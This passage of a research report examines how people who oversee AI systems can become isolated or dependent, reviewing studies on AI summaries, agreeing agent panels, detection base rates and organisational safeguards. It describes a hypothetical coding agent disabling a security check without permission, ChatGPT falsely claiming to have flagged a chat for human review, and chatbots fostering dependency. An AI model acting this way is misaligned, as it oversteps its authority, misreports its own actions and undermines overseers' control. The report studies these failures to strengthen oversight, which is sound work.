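Using AI lowered these ratings by 0.24 points on average. The drop was largest for brainstorming, at 0.41 points, and was 0.26 points for getting feedback on a piece of work, the task most like a reviewer's. It made no significant difference whether the AI helped with the task or did all of it, or whether participants worked remotely or in an office in their real jobs.

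Whether colleagues could see the exchange with the AI mattered more. Ratings were 0.31 points lower when the AI use was private than when it took place in a shared workspace. Since about half the AI scenarios were private, these figures imply that private use lowered ratings by roughly 0.4 points and shared use by less than 0.1.

Participants were reporting what they would do in imaginary situations, and their average answer still leaned towards asking. The researchers had also excluded people who distrusted AI. Asking less can be sensible, because colleagues who get fewer trivial questions may have more patience for serious ones. But a reviewer's questions are about the agent itself. If the reviewer asks the agent whether switching off a security check was reasonable, a good answer isn't a second opinion, though it may save time.

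Some participants in Zhao and colleagues' trial went back to asking people once they stopped using AI. A reviewer who stopped using AI could probably go back to asking coworkers too, provided those coworkers are still there.

### Briefings and summaries

Executives and regulators are less likely to stop consulting colleagues because of a chatbot, but they depend heavily on what other people send them. Graves, who warned that an AI agent could frame an intelligence briefing before the analyst starts to think, compares the danger to Israel's failure to foresee the war of October 1973. Israeli intelligence had reports of Egyptian and Syrian preparations, but it underestimated their importance because it assumed that Egypt would not attack without air superiority and that Syria would not attack alone.

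Graves also compares AI agents to Kim Philby, who spied for the Soviet Union while running British counterintelligence against it. Philby could steal his service's information and also influence how the service interpreted it. An AI agent might have similar influence without any motive. If an agency found out six months later that the AI had distorted its analysis, it would have to work out which past judgments to reopen.

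This argument relies on analogies to people. The failure of 1973 happened without AI, so a briefing written by humans is not a neutral standard. But AI could make the problem harder to notice if a whole agency used the same briefing tool. Two analysts who compared notes would then agree because both had started from the same selection of reports. An independent briefing would at least give them something to compare that selection with.

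Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, tested whether summaries shift opinion by showing 2,004 people mock search results on publicly debated health issues. Some pages had no AI summary, while others had one that stressed either benefits or harms. Each kind of summary moved attitudes towards its position by about a quarter of a standard deviation. A randomly chosen reader of a benefits summary would hold a more favourable view than a randomly chosen reader of a harms summary about 64 times in 100.

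The effects on what people intended to do were weaker, and only the summaries about harms had a clear effect. In some comparisons, people who knew less about the issue or trusted AI more were easier to persuade. An executive who only has time to read summaries may be similarly easy to persuade, while the tester who ran the experiments is probably harder to persuade.

Readers may not realise how much a summary has affected them. *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with 278 people that compared customers' product reviews with AI summaries of such reviews. Both changed participants' opinions of the products. Participants said they preferred the customers' reviews, but they often underestimated how much the summaries influenced them. An official who is sure they relied on the raw test results could also be underestimating the influence of an AI summary.

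Checking a summary for errors may not reveal its slant. *Frame In, Frame Out* (2025) gives an example in which an AI news summary described "a growing scandal" over meat products. The human-written summary of the same article didn't use that framing, though both could be compatible with the facts. In the hypothetical reviewer's case, a summary saying that the agent disabled a security check without permission would alarm an executive, while one saying that it worked around a check that was blocking the release would not, even though both might be true.

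### Writing with an AI assistant

Overseers also write reports, and AI suggestions can influence the writer's opinions as well as the text. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some had an AI assistant set up to favour one side, which affected both what they wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

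*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* found a similar effect from autocomplete suggestions in two experiments with 2,582 people. Participants tended not to notice the bias or the change in their own views, and warnings did not protect them. Mor Naaman, who worked on both studies, told Scientific American that the researchers had warned people before and after writing.

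This seems to conflict with the eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues, in which a chatbot's covert arguments hardly changed anyone's mind. But the writing assistants made suggestions on the same issue the survey asked about, shortly before people took it. The writing experiments are therefore better evidence about a report an overseer is drafting today than about what that overseer will believe next year.

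*Reactive Writers* (2026) reports that people who write with AI suggestions spend less effort recalling their own ideas and more evaluating and developing the AI's, which may explain how the suggestions influence them. A tester who drafts an incident report this way might polish a plausible account of what the model did and never recall the odd detail that made the incident worth reporting.

The report's readers may be misled too. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) examines how AI help systematically changes readers' impressions of writers and their opinions. If an assistant made a tester's alarmed note sound calm, the executive who received it could misjudge how worried the tester was, even though the tester had consulted a colleague in the ordinary way.

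### Several AI agents with one opinion

Curated companionship goes further than a slanted summary because the AI also provides the overseer's companions. The closest experimental test is *Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (Song, Tan and colleagues, 2024), in which 94 people discussed two social issues, including whether to allow self-driving cars on public roads, with one, three or five AI agents. The agents agreed with the participant on one issue and disagreed on the other. They made the same arguments regardless of their number, so a larger group gave participants no extra information.

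People who disagreed with three agents moved about half a point towards the agents' view on a six-point scale, while those who disagreed with a single agent moved slightly away from its view. Five agents were no more persuasive than three, and some participants rejected their arguments outright. But more people felt pressure to agree when there were more agents: 1 of 31 with one, 4 of 33 with three and 6 of 30 with five. One participant compared the five agents to "a high school clique".

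An AI host pointed out to some participants that all the other agents agreed, which may have added to that feeling. The groups were small, and most participants felt no pressure. Experiments with robots have had mixed results. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) describes one in which people did not significantly conform to a group of robots, another in which they did, and a third in which children conformed but adults tended to resist.

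The reviewer in the invented case already thinks well of the agent, so other agents would be more likely to agree with the reviewer than to argue. When Song's agents agreed with participants, their views became more extreme with five agents than with three. But the single-agent group fell in between and did not differ significantly from either, so this is weak evidence that several agreeing agents make people's views more extreme than one does.

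In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) asked 348 people in Japan to make predictions that had right answers, such as whether a defendant would reoffend. Participants answered, read the advice of one, three or five AI advisers, and then answered again. Each adviser was right 70 per cent of the time.

People with three advisers usually followed them when all three agreed, even when their own first answer had been right. The table shows how often people kept a correct answer when most of the advisers were wrong.

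| Prediction | All three advisers wrong | Two wrong, one right |
|---|---|---|
| A person's income | 21% | 60% |
| Whether a defendant would reoffend | 42% | 75% |
| Whether someone wanted a second date | 32% | 65% |

People were far more likely to keep a correct answer when one adviser dissented. The researchers didn't assign the disagreements at random, so participants may also have been less sure of their answers in the cases all three advisers got wrong. Following a unanimous panel was also often reasonable. On two of the three tasks, people's final answers were more accurate with three advisers than with one, although five advisers were no better than one on any task.

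Agreement among advisers is stronger evidence when they make their mistakes independently. If three advisers are each right 70 per cent of the time and err independently, they will all be right in 34.3 per cent of cases and all wrong in 2.7 per cent, so a unanimous answer is right about 93 per cent of the time. If the three are copies of one model that always give the same answer, their unanimous answer is right only 70 per cent of the time. A reviewer who asks three agents built on the same model about the disabled security check may think their shared answer is close to certain when it is no more reliable than one agent's opinion.

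Putting people and agents in the same group may not solve this. According to *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026), people tended to resist wording they thought came from an AI, but were also drawn towards wording close to the group's norm. As the proportion of agents rose, the agents' wording clustered more tightly and the pressure to conform grew. People's resistance weakened as they spent more time with the agents. A team that adds agents to its discussions one at a time might not notice when the agents begin to set the norm.

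### How developers check coding agents

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* reports interviews with 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025, 12 of them from Microsoft, where the researchers also worked. At least one developer treated agreement between agents as a safety check. This developer often gave two agents the same prompt and was more confident in the result when their answers were similar.

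The developers used four main shortcuts when they reviewed an agent's finished work:

- They treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the code, the agent's reasons or its summary of changes, and expected any problem to stand out.
- They trusted the agent when they didn't know the subject well enough to judge.

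The agent under review writes the plans and summaries, and sometimes the tests, so a developer who relies on them lets the agent select the evidence. One developer estimated that an agent's explanations of its own actions were wrong about 10 per cent of the time but always sounded confident. Most of the developers rarely watched an agent while it worked, but one read and approved every line of code because colleagues would rely on knowing exactly what it did.

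Mitchell and colleagues cite these interviews in arguing that overseeing AI agents wears people down. The two papers share an author, Samir Passi, so they don't independently confirm each other. Mitchell and colleagues also cite research in which users took a fluent style or the presence of citations as a sign of accuracy, and studies of other automated systems in which people became less vigilant and lost skills they no longer practised. An overseer who seldom writes code may eventually be unable to spot a fault, however carefully they look.

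Some people think these effects are modest and will fade as users adapt, as they did with search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine gives users results to evaluate, while an agent asks them to authorise actions as it works. That difference is real, but people may still adapt, and interviews from one summer can't show whether they have. The developers also gave their agents fairly small tasks, and someone who only glanced at the plan would miss much more on a longer task.

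Nothing in the interviews suggests emotional dependency. A developer who compares two agents' answers does not seem devoted to either. Another looked forward to a time when good tests would let AI regenerate a whole program, and said there was "no attachment" to the code. The researchers asked about work, not feelings, so a developer who was fond of an agent might not have mentioned it. But these shortcuts have simpler explanations, such as lack of time and the volume of code. Lost attention and skill, unlike dependency, should improve with rest and practice.

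### AI tools that bring in other people

The same kinds of tool can also help overseers consult people and see more. One interviewed developer had an agent draw a diagram of how data moved through a large change, which made it easier to check that the main parts were there and properly connected. Gallo (2026) is mostly critical of AI in *How AI Damages Work Relationships* but accepts that it can help people prepare for difficult conversations. A reviewer could use it to rehearse telling a manager that a popular agent has a serious fault.

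AI could also supply disagreement. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) explores agents that challenge social influence when groups make decisions. In Tsuchiya and Baba's experiment, a single dissenting adviser helped people keep their correct answers, which suggests why this might work, but the dissenter in those cases was right. An agent that objected to everything would often be wrong, and a team might soon learn to ignore it.

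The most direct evidence supports shared workspaces. Participants in the experiment by Chow and colleagues said they would find it easier to ask for help if colleagues could already see the background and the effort they had made. Some workers may still prefer to keep their AI use private, since other studies have found that people judge colleagues who use AI to be lazier or less competent. A shared workspace also needs other people in it. The colleagues in the scenarios were peers who knew the team's work, but the invented reviewer is the only person who reads the agent's changes.

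## Warning signs and how reliably they can be detected

To check whether an overseer has become isolated or emotionally dependent, an employer could look at what the AI system writes, how the overseer behaves and how managers have arranged the work. Nobody appears to have tested any of these signs on people who oversee AI, and some are based only on reasoning about how isolation or dependency would affect a person's work.

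*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages between chatbots and 19 people who reported psychological harm from using them. All 19 logs contained signs of delusional thinking. In more than a third of their messages, the chatbots ascribed grand significance to the user. In others, they claimed a unique understanding of the user or explained away evidence against a favourite theory. The users often worried that someone would erase "their" chatbot, and devised rituals and coded messages to carry its memory into the next session.

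These signs clearly occur in harmful conversations. But Moore and colleagues had no comparison group of people who talked to chatbots just as much and came to no harm, so we can't tell how often the same signs occur in harmless conversations. The table combines their findings with evidence from earlier sections, and its last column marks the signs that we only infer would apply to overseers.

| Where to look | Sign | Evidence | Status |
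|---|---|---|---|
| AI output | Discourages contact with other people | Messages from AI companions questioned why users were with a boyfriend (Chen and Hiniker) | Observed in companion chatbots |
| AI output | Claims to understand the user as nobody else does | Logs of harmed users (Moore and colleagues) | Observed in chatbots |
| AI output | Explains away contrary evidence | The same logs | Observed in chatbots |
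| AI output | Guilt or pressure at parting | Many replies to goodbyes from companion apps were manipulative (De Freitas and colleagues) | Observed in companion apps |
| Overseer | Secrecy about conversations | An FBI handler and a prison supervisor hid their relationships | Inferred from human cases |
| Overseer | Fewer consultations | People expected to seek less feedback from a colleague after using AI (Chow and colleagues) | Inferred from imagined scenarios |
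| Overseer | Distress at replacement | Some users grieved for GPT-4o | Observed in ordinary users |
| Overseer | Defends the system before looking at evidence | The FBI handler dismissed a source who had warned about a double agent | Inferred from a human case |
| Organisation | One person always paired with one system | The same handler ran one source for 18 years | Inferred from a human case |
| Organisation | Falling rate of objections | Hospital staff approved an AI tool's plans faster over time (Ehsan and colleagues) | Inferred from a related change |

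### Innocent explanations

A chatbot's output can look alarming because of what the user typed. In the logs that Moore and colleagues studied, a chatbot was 7.4 times more likely to express romantic interest in the three messages after a user had done so. An auditor who read only the chatbot's messages might blame it for an exchange the user had started. A coding agent's warning signs would probably be less dramatic, such as a message saying there is no need to bother the security team. Nobody appears to have searched workplace logs for messages like that.

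The signs in an overseer's behaviour can also have innocent causes. A tester may keep conversations secret because their employment contract requires it, so secrecy is a stronger warning sign if the tester hides logs from colleagues who have a right to read them. People also consult others less as they learn a job. Someone who is upset about losing an AI agent may only be worried about a deadline, in which case an equally good replacement should satisfy them.

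A man whose friend had developed delusions while using ChatGPT told 404 Media that the friend talked as if the delusions were obviously true, and that it was like talking to "a cult member". It would be worrying if an overseer defended an AI system that way. But an engineer who has investigated forty baseless complaints about an agent may be right to dismiss the forty-first. A manager can at least check whether the engineer opened the log before defending the agent.

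Overseers can't count on noticing the signs in themselves. Reboot's *Surviving AI Psychosis* is a first-person account by someone who had written a master's thesis on how people become attached to AI companions, and still ended up in a psychiatric ward a few months after starting to discuss philosophy with ChatGPT. This is only one case, though, and psychosis is far more extreme than dependency.

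The signs in the organisation are the easiest to count, because work records show who reviewed what and how often they objected, without anyone having to read private conversations. They are also the least specific. A reviewer should object less often if the agent improves. The drop would be more worrying if a newcomer objected to many more of the same changes. Long pairings are mostly harmless, as the FBI's review of its other Chinese sources suggested, but they would make a problem hard for anyone else to see.

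### Testing models for manipulation

A company can test a model for manipulative habits before any overseer works with it. *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models in 1,000 invented situations in which a user wanted, for example, comfort or advice on a purchase. Each model received a hidden goal and a description of the user's weaknesses, then exchanged four rounds of messages with GPT-4o, which played the user. GPT-4o also scored every dialogue from 0 to 10 on 15 manipulative strategies, including "dependency", which covers implying that the user can rely only on the AI.

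Dependency and emotional blackmail appeared mainly in the later rounds, so a test that stopped after one question would probably miss them. Even four rounds are very few compared with months of daily work.

People also scored 1,680 of the dialogues. After the researchers adjusted for each person's scoring habits, the human scores correlated with the AI judge's at 0.459. The paper treats this as strong support for the AI judge, but either set of scores accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the other. The judge's instructions also told it not to give a zero lightly. The scores don't measure rates of manipulation in ordinary use, since every model had a hidden goal to pursue. They are more useful for comparing models.

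DeepSeek-V3.2's dependency score varied greatly with its instructions. It rose by 0.70 points when they favoured outcomes such as prolonging the conversation or making the user more dependent, and fell by 1.41 points when they stressed the user's autonomy. GPT-5.4's influence on the simulated user hardly changed in either case. An employer who suspects that a third party has tampered with an agent should therefore read its standing instructions as well as its conversations.

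*Agentic Relationship Harm* (Tan, Igarashi and Echizen, 2026) tested whether an AI agent would help one person manipulate another. A foreign intelligence service might want such help when cultivating a tester. Half of the 110 requests came from a would-be manipulator and half from someone worried about being manipulated. An agent built on Llama 3.2, which can run on a local computer, gave harmful help with 69 per cent of the manipulators' requests. A general safety instruction reduced this to 60 per cent, and a filter designed for relationships reduced it to zero.

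The count of zero harmful outputs is weaker evidence than it seems, because the filter blocked what an AI judge had marked as harmful and the same judge then checked the rest. A different judge model also found none, which is better evidence. Three people who labelled 60 of the outputs agreed only moderately about which were harmful, scoring 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

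In the main test, the filter's input included whether each request came from a manipulator or a potential victim. Without that information, it blocked 38 answers to manipulators and one to a potential victim, who had asked whether it was manipulative for a chat partner to claim that no one else understood them. An overseer who described the same behaviour in a report could set off a similar false alarm.

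### The Brooks transcripts

In May 2025 Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old Canadian with no history of mental illness, came to believe over 21 days that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics powerful enough to take down the internet, according to *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals* (Zeff, 2025). His conversation with ChatGPT was more than a million words long. Steven Adler, who had worked at OpenAI for four years, later studied the transcripts with Brooks's permission.

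Adler analysed ChatGPT's messages to Brooks using classifiers (programs that sort messages into categories) that OpenAI had developed and published as part of research with MIT. According to Landymore's *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis*, the classifiers marked more than 85 per cent of the messages as showing "unwavering agreement" and more than 90 per cent as affirming Brooks's "uniqueness". Adler concluded that anyone at OpenAI who had used the company's own tools could have seen the signs.

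He may be right, but he already knew the outcome. The percentages come from one man's conversation, so they can't show how often the classifiers would flag a harmless one. A coding agent that follows sensible instructions all day might also score high on agreement. Before using these classifiers on overseers, a company would need to know how often the classifiers flag the logs of reviewers who are doing their jobs well.

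The case also shows that detection does not help if nobody acts on it. In *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025), Adler said the classifiers' signal "was disconnected from the rest of the safety loop". Brooks eventually recognised the delusion with help from Google's Gemini chatbot. He wrote to OpenAI's support staff about the psychological harm, and they sent mostly generic replies, including advice on personalisation settings. OpenAI told Nolan that the conversations involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that the company had since improved how ChatGPT responds to people in distress.

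When Brooks demanded that ChatGPT report itself, it produced messages saying that it had flagged the conversation for human review, which it had no ability to do. Adler knew how these systems worked, but the messages were so insistent that he asked OpenAI whether it had added the feature. Overseers should check a system's account of its own monitoring against a source outside the system before accepting it.

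### A second model that reads the conversation

A second AI model could read the whole conversation for signs of attachment, instead of classifying single messages. *Response and Prompt Evaluation to Prevent Parasocial Relationships with Chatbots* (2025) tested this on 30 invented dialogues. Ten showed a "parasocial" relationship (a one-sided attachment), ten showed a flattering chatbot but no such relationship, and ten showed neither. After every message, a Claude model read the dialogue so far and classified it five times as parasocial or not.

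| Votes needed to raise an alarm | Parasocial dialogues flagged | Flattering dialogues wrongly flagged | Neutral dialogues wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| At least three | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| At least one | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

The perfect result in the first row is encouraging, but the sample is so tiny that the result is compatible with a test that catches only 74 per cent of parasocial dialogues, or one that wrongly flags 14 per cent of the others. Claude wrote the dialogues, which were probably far more blatant than real ones. The model detected them within one to three messages, in one case from the user's opening remark alone, "You're the only source I trust now." A reviewer who grew attached over six months would be unlikely to begin that way.

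Real conversations are harder to judge. Moore and colleagues had a Gemini model label every message in their logs. In a sample of 560 labels, 77.9 per cent matched the majority view of three human raters. The raters often disagreed with one another too, so some of the difficulty lies in the categories themselves. Even a perfect label would describe only one message, while an employer wants to know about a person's judgment over months.

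An accurate detector could be very useful during a conversation. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), 488 people sought advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden objective. Some participants saw labels that named and explained the chatbot's manipulative tactics. Their beliefs moved 78 per cent less towards the chatbot's objective than those of participants without labels. But every participant talked to a manipulative chatbot, so the experiment can't show how false labels would affect trust in an honest one.

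Presentation also mattered. The 12 participants in a pilot read short tags beneath the messages but seldom used a detailed side panel, which they found overwhelming. A busy overseer would probably ignore such a panel too.

### Asking people to watch for signs

In June 2026 the US Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which investigates people for security clearances, advised watching for concerning conversations with AI companions. The University of Alabama in Huntsville's *ORS Security Bulletin* (2026), issued the same month, says AI companions are a concern partly because they raise questions about judgment, foreign influence and the handling of sensitive information, and because users may reveal highly personal details without understanding who stores or shares them.

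This advice makes sense if the worry is that a foreign service will find out who is lonely and what they know. It fits AI overseers less well, because an overseer could become attached to a system at work without using a companion app. Colleagues seldom see either kind of conversation, so they must rely on what the person reveals. Nobody appears to have measured how often their impressions are right. Observers must also decide for themselves what counts as "concerning", and someone who finds AI companions ridiculous will presumably report more people than someone who has one. Such reports could invade people's privacy or flag people only because they hold unpopular views about AI.

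### Four true alarms and fifty false ones

Suppose a company has 1,000 staff who oversee AI systems, and 5 of them have become dependent enough to affect their work. Suppose also that a test catches 80 per cent of affected people and wrongly flags 5 per cent of everyone else. It will find 4 of the 5 affected people, but it will also flag about 50 of the other 995, so only about 7 per cent of the people it flags will be affected.

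The test is reasonably accurate, but most of its alarms are false because the base rate, which is how common a condition is in a group before any testing, is low. Nobody knows the real rate among overseers. OpenAI estimates that 0.15 per cent of its weekly users show possible heightened attachment, which would imply one or two people in 1,000. That figure may not be reliable, since Adler has warned, in a post that Santa Clara University quotes, that AI companies are more inclined to publish material that reflects well on them. If the true rate were 4 per cent, the same test would find 32 affected people and wrongly flag 48, so two alarms in five would be correct.

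Moore and colleagues had the same difficulty with rare messages. Their model flagged 133 messages as expressing violent thoughts, but two researchers read them all and judged that only 82 did. Nearly four in ten of these flags were wrong, even though the model had wrongly flagged well under one message in 1,000. It did better with suicidal thoughts, where 69 of 81 flags were right.

Frequent testing can wrongly flag more people. If the test's mistakes varied at random from month to month, a company that ran it monthly would wrongly flag 46 per cent of its unaffected staff at least once in a year.

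A second test of the people flagged would remove most of the false alarms if it were as accurate as the first and made its mistakes independently. It would keep 80 per cent of the 4 true alarms and 5 per cent of the 50 false ones, leaving about 3 true alarms and 2 or 3 false ones. But the company would then miss about two of the five affected people instead of one. The table shows how quickly the benefit shrinks if the second test makes some of the same mistakes as the first.

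| Tests used | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| First test only | 4 | 50 | 7% |
| Independent second test | 3 | 2 or 3 | 56% |
| Second test that repeats the first result for half the people | 3 or 4 | 26 | 12% |
| Second test that always repeats the first result | 4 | 50 | 7% |

### Why independent tests are hard to find

The cheapest second test is to run the same model again, but it is likely to repeat its mistakes. In the experiment with 30 dialogues, the majority of the five votes was wrong for six flattering dialogues and no neutral ones. A reviewer whose agent flatters them could therefore trigger repeated false alarms. A model from another company might do no better, because flattery and attachment can look similar in a transcript.

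Human judgment can share these weaknesses. Suppose the first test is a check of the logs and the second is an interview with the reviewer's manager. Both may flag a reviewer who jokes with the agent and talks about it fondly at lunch, even if that reviewer reports every fault. A reviewer who wants to hide an attachment will avoid showing affection in the logs or at lunch, so both tests will miss it. If the manager already knows that the log check flagged someone, that person's ordinary behaviour may start to look suspicious.

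Tests that use different kinds of evidence are more likely to be independent. One might look for signs of attachment in the reviewer's conversations, another might count how often the reviewer consulted colleagues, and a third might have an engineer recheck some approved changes without knowing about any alarm. But these tests also measure different things, so their results can differ without any of them being wrong. For example, if a reviewer is isolated but not attached to the AI, the second test could correctly raise an alarm when the first does not.

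### The signs in the reviewer's case

The hypothetical reviewer has been the only person reading the coding agent's changes since the first day. This is an organisational warning sign, but it would be true of anyone in the job, so it isn't evidence about this reviewer's feelings.

Suppose the reviewer objected to 12 of every 100 changes in the first month and 3 of every 100 in the sixth. The agent may have become better at the company's code, or the reviewer may have stopped looking closely, and the objection rate alone is not enough to tell which. Counting how often the reviewer consulted colleagues wouldn't help either, because the reviewer had none to consult at the start, so the count has not fallen.

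A model that read the conversations would find months of friendly explanations and perhaps some praise for the reviewer's judgment. It might well raise an alarm, but if it were as accurate as the test in the example, and dependency were as rare, the alarm would have only about a 7 per cent chance of being right. That is far too low to justify an accusation, but it could justify asking another engineer to read ten of the approved changes, which would take little effort and might be worth doing anyway.

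The reviewer's response to the log entry on the disabled security check is more informative than any of this. A reviewer who reports it that afternoon is doing the job, even if they are fond of the agent. One who first asks the agent for an explanation may just be thorough. If the reviewer has reported nothing after three weeks, someone else needs to examine the payment system, whether the cause is dependency, tiredness or too much work. But only a second person who reads the log could notice the delay.

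## Organisational safeguards and the evidence that they work

### Two people on one decision

Giving the reviewer a partner is the simplest way to make sure somebody notices such a delay. Two-person decisions are already routine where one mistake or betrayal could be catastrophic. The US military does not let anyone work on a nuclear weapon alone, and each of the two people must know enough to recognise an unauthorised act by the other. Many software companies use a milder version, in which someone other than the author must approve code before it goes into a product. The rule makes an overseer less isolated, because a second person has read the same output and can disagree about it.

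Laboratory tests of joint decision-making as a safeguard against corruption have had surprisingly poor results. *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab* (Schikora, 2011) added a two-person rule to a standard corruption game and found that corrupt behaviour increased. *Group Decision Making in a Corruption Experiment* (Bühren, Li and colleagues, 2015) compared groups with individuals in China and Germany and found that groups were more corrupt, both in paying bribes and in taking them. *Do two bribe less than one?* (Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch, 2019) applied the two-person rule to the people offering bribes. The rule made no difference in a single encounter but reduced bribes when encounters were repeated.

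People who decide together can talk each other into something, especially if both benefit from it. This could happen with two reviewers who share a deadline and both like the agent. A second reviewer from the security team, whose bonus doesn't depend on the release date, would have less reason to go along.

The partner should also reach a verdict before hearing the reviewer's. If each of them misses one fault in five and their mistakes are independent, both will miss only one in 25, compared with one in five if the partner trusts the reviewer. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) supports judging separately, although it paired a person with an AI system. The two judged each case independently, and a tiebreaker settled any disagreement. This produced more accurate decisions than showing the person the AI's answer first, because people could not tell good advice from bad well enough and ignored too much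 of the good advice.

Double reading roughly doubles the cost of review, so few companies would do it for everything. They could reserve it for changes that could do serious damage.

### Review by an outsider

Two partners who work together for a year may come to share an inflated opinion of the agent. Someone who works with neither can periodically check a sample of their decisions. Similarly, at American accounting firms, a person outside the audit team must review each public company's audit before the firm issues its report. Gaube and colleagues give a hospital example, in which a senior radiologist audits the decisions of colleagues who read brain scans with an AI tool.

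The chance of finding a fault by sampling approved changes depends on the size of the sample. Suppose 2 in every 100 approved changes contain a fault an outsider would recognise. An outsider who reads ten random changes a month has an 18 per cent chance of finding at least one fault in any one month and a 70 per cent chance over six months. Sampling can therefore expose a habit of lax approval, but it is a poor way to catch a single urgent fault.

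An outsider who doesn't know the code will work slowly and may want AI help. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people who reviewed court judgments with an AI assistant generally did better than unaided reviewers and better than the assistant alone. They caught most of the assistant's mistakes, but they also accepted some wrong recommendations on points that unaided reviewers judged correctly. The study measured accuracy, and the reviewers had no long relationship with the assistant, so the results don't show how often an outsider would spot a colleague's misplaced loyalty.

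### Staff rotation

Rotation ends the relationship by moving the overseer to another job. Governments use it mainly against bribery. A German directive of 1998 required federal employees in posts prone to corruption to change jobs every five years, according to *The efficacy of geographic staff rotation in preventing corruption*, a review by the anti-corruption research centre U4. By 2016, 13 of the 20 countries that reported to a G20 working group were rotating their customs officers.

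Abbink ran the best-known test of staff rotation, a laboratory experiment with students in Bonn (*Staff Rotation*, 1999; published in 2004 as *Staff rotation as an anti-corruption policy*). In each of 30 rounds, a student playing a firm could offer up to nine units of play money to a student playing an official. The official then chose between two decisions. One gave the firm 20 units more than the other, but cost the official 6 and took 3 from each of the 16 other people in the session. Each accepted bribe carried a 0.3 per cent risk that both players would lose everything they had won.

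When the players met a random partner in each round, the average bribe was 1.65 units, compared with 2.93 when the same two people stayed together. Officials made the harmful decision in 14.3 per cent of rounds, compared with 43.3 per cent in fixed pairs. They were less likely to return the favour even after being offered a bribe, presumably because they could not expect another from the same person. The figures for fixed pairs came from an earlier experiment, so Abbink did not assign people to the two arrangements at random. A later experiment, *Committed to reciprocate on a bribe or blow the whistle* (2020), found that rotation did not reduce the share of firms that offered bribes, but officials accepted fewer of them.

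These effects are large, but they come from breaking up a bargain. A reviewer who is lenient with a coding agent has usually made no bargain with it, though the prospect of continuing to work together pleasantly might work a little like one. Abbink also changed the partners every round, which no employer could do, and did not measure the drawbacks of changing them.

Evidence from real workplaces on staff rotation is limited. U4 describes a customs office in Moldova that replaced 80 per cent of its staff and then collected more revenue in a week than in the previous month. But governments often introduce rotation after a scandal, when people are being more careful anyway. Staff can also undermine rotation, as when a customs employee in Mexico sold the secret rotation schedule to criminals. Romania ended compulsory rotation for sensitive posts in 2016, partly because people associated it with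 punishment under communism.

Studies of auditors have better data. Since 2002, American law has required the partner in charge of a public company's audit to hand over after five years, in case the partner grows too close to the client. Gipper, Hail and Leuz, in *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure*, found no evidence that audit quality declined over those five years, and little benefit from the new partner's fresh look. Their data covered 2,385 compulsory handovers, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Should U.S. Broaden Mandate on Auditor Rotation?* (2020). *Mandatory Audit Partner Rotations and Audit Quality in the United States* also found no clear improvement after 171 handovers, and found limited evidence that serious errors became more likely, perhaps because the new partner knew the client less well.

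New partners do seem to find old mistakes. In the larger study, companies announced more corrections of past accounts in the first two years after a handover. *U.S. Audit Partner Rotations* (Laurion, Lawrence and Ryans, 2017) also found more discoveries of past errors, with no change in how often new ones occurred. Finding old mistakes might also be the main benefit of rotating the people who oversee an AI, since a newcomer could find faults that a predecessor had let through out of fondness for the system.

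These studies suggest that a company gains little by moving overseers every few months, and it loses knowledge of the system with each move. They don't show that long relationships are safe, because every partner knew the job would end after five years. They therefore provide little evidence about someone like the FBI handler Smith, who ran one source for 18 years.

Accounting firms often have the incoming partner shadow the outgoing one before a handover, so that the newcomer starts with some knowledge of the work. A new reviewer who shadowed the old one would learn how the payment system works, but might also pick up the old reviewer's opinion of the agent. The new reviewer could form an independent view by reading a batch of past approvals before the two first meet.

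### When every overseer uses the same model

Rotating reviewers can end one person's attachment to an AI system, but it does little about a pressure that acts on every reviewer, because the system stays the same. The new reviewer will ask the same agent to explain its changes, and may check the answers with an assistant built on the same model. If training has made the model agreeable, it will agree with the new reviewer too. An agent with a memory may also keep the record of its months with the previous reviewer.

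Using several AI advisers helps less than one might expect, because they tend to make the same errors. If the errors of any two of *n* forecasters have correlation *r*, the group is equivalent to *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent forecasters. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found that ten agents built on one model were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. As a group they were right 67.6 per cent of the time, slightly less often than a single agent.

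Switching to another company's model doesn't solve the problem. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave 568 forecasting questions to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. By the same formula, the three models were equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. Spiro cites typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters, which would make three people equivalent to about 1.9 to 2.5.

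Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that when two models on one leaderboard both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent by chance. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend and warns that people may leave more of the checking to AI just as models' mistakes become harder to detect and more alike.

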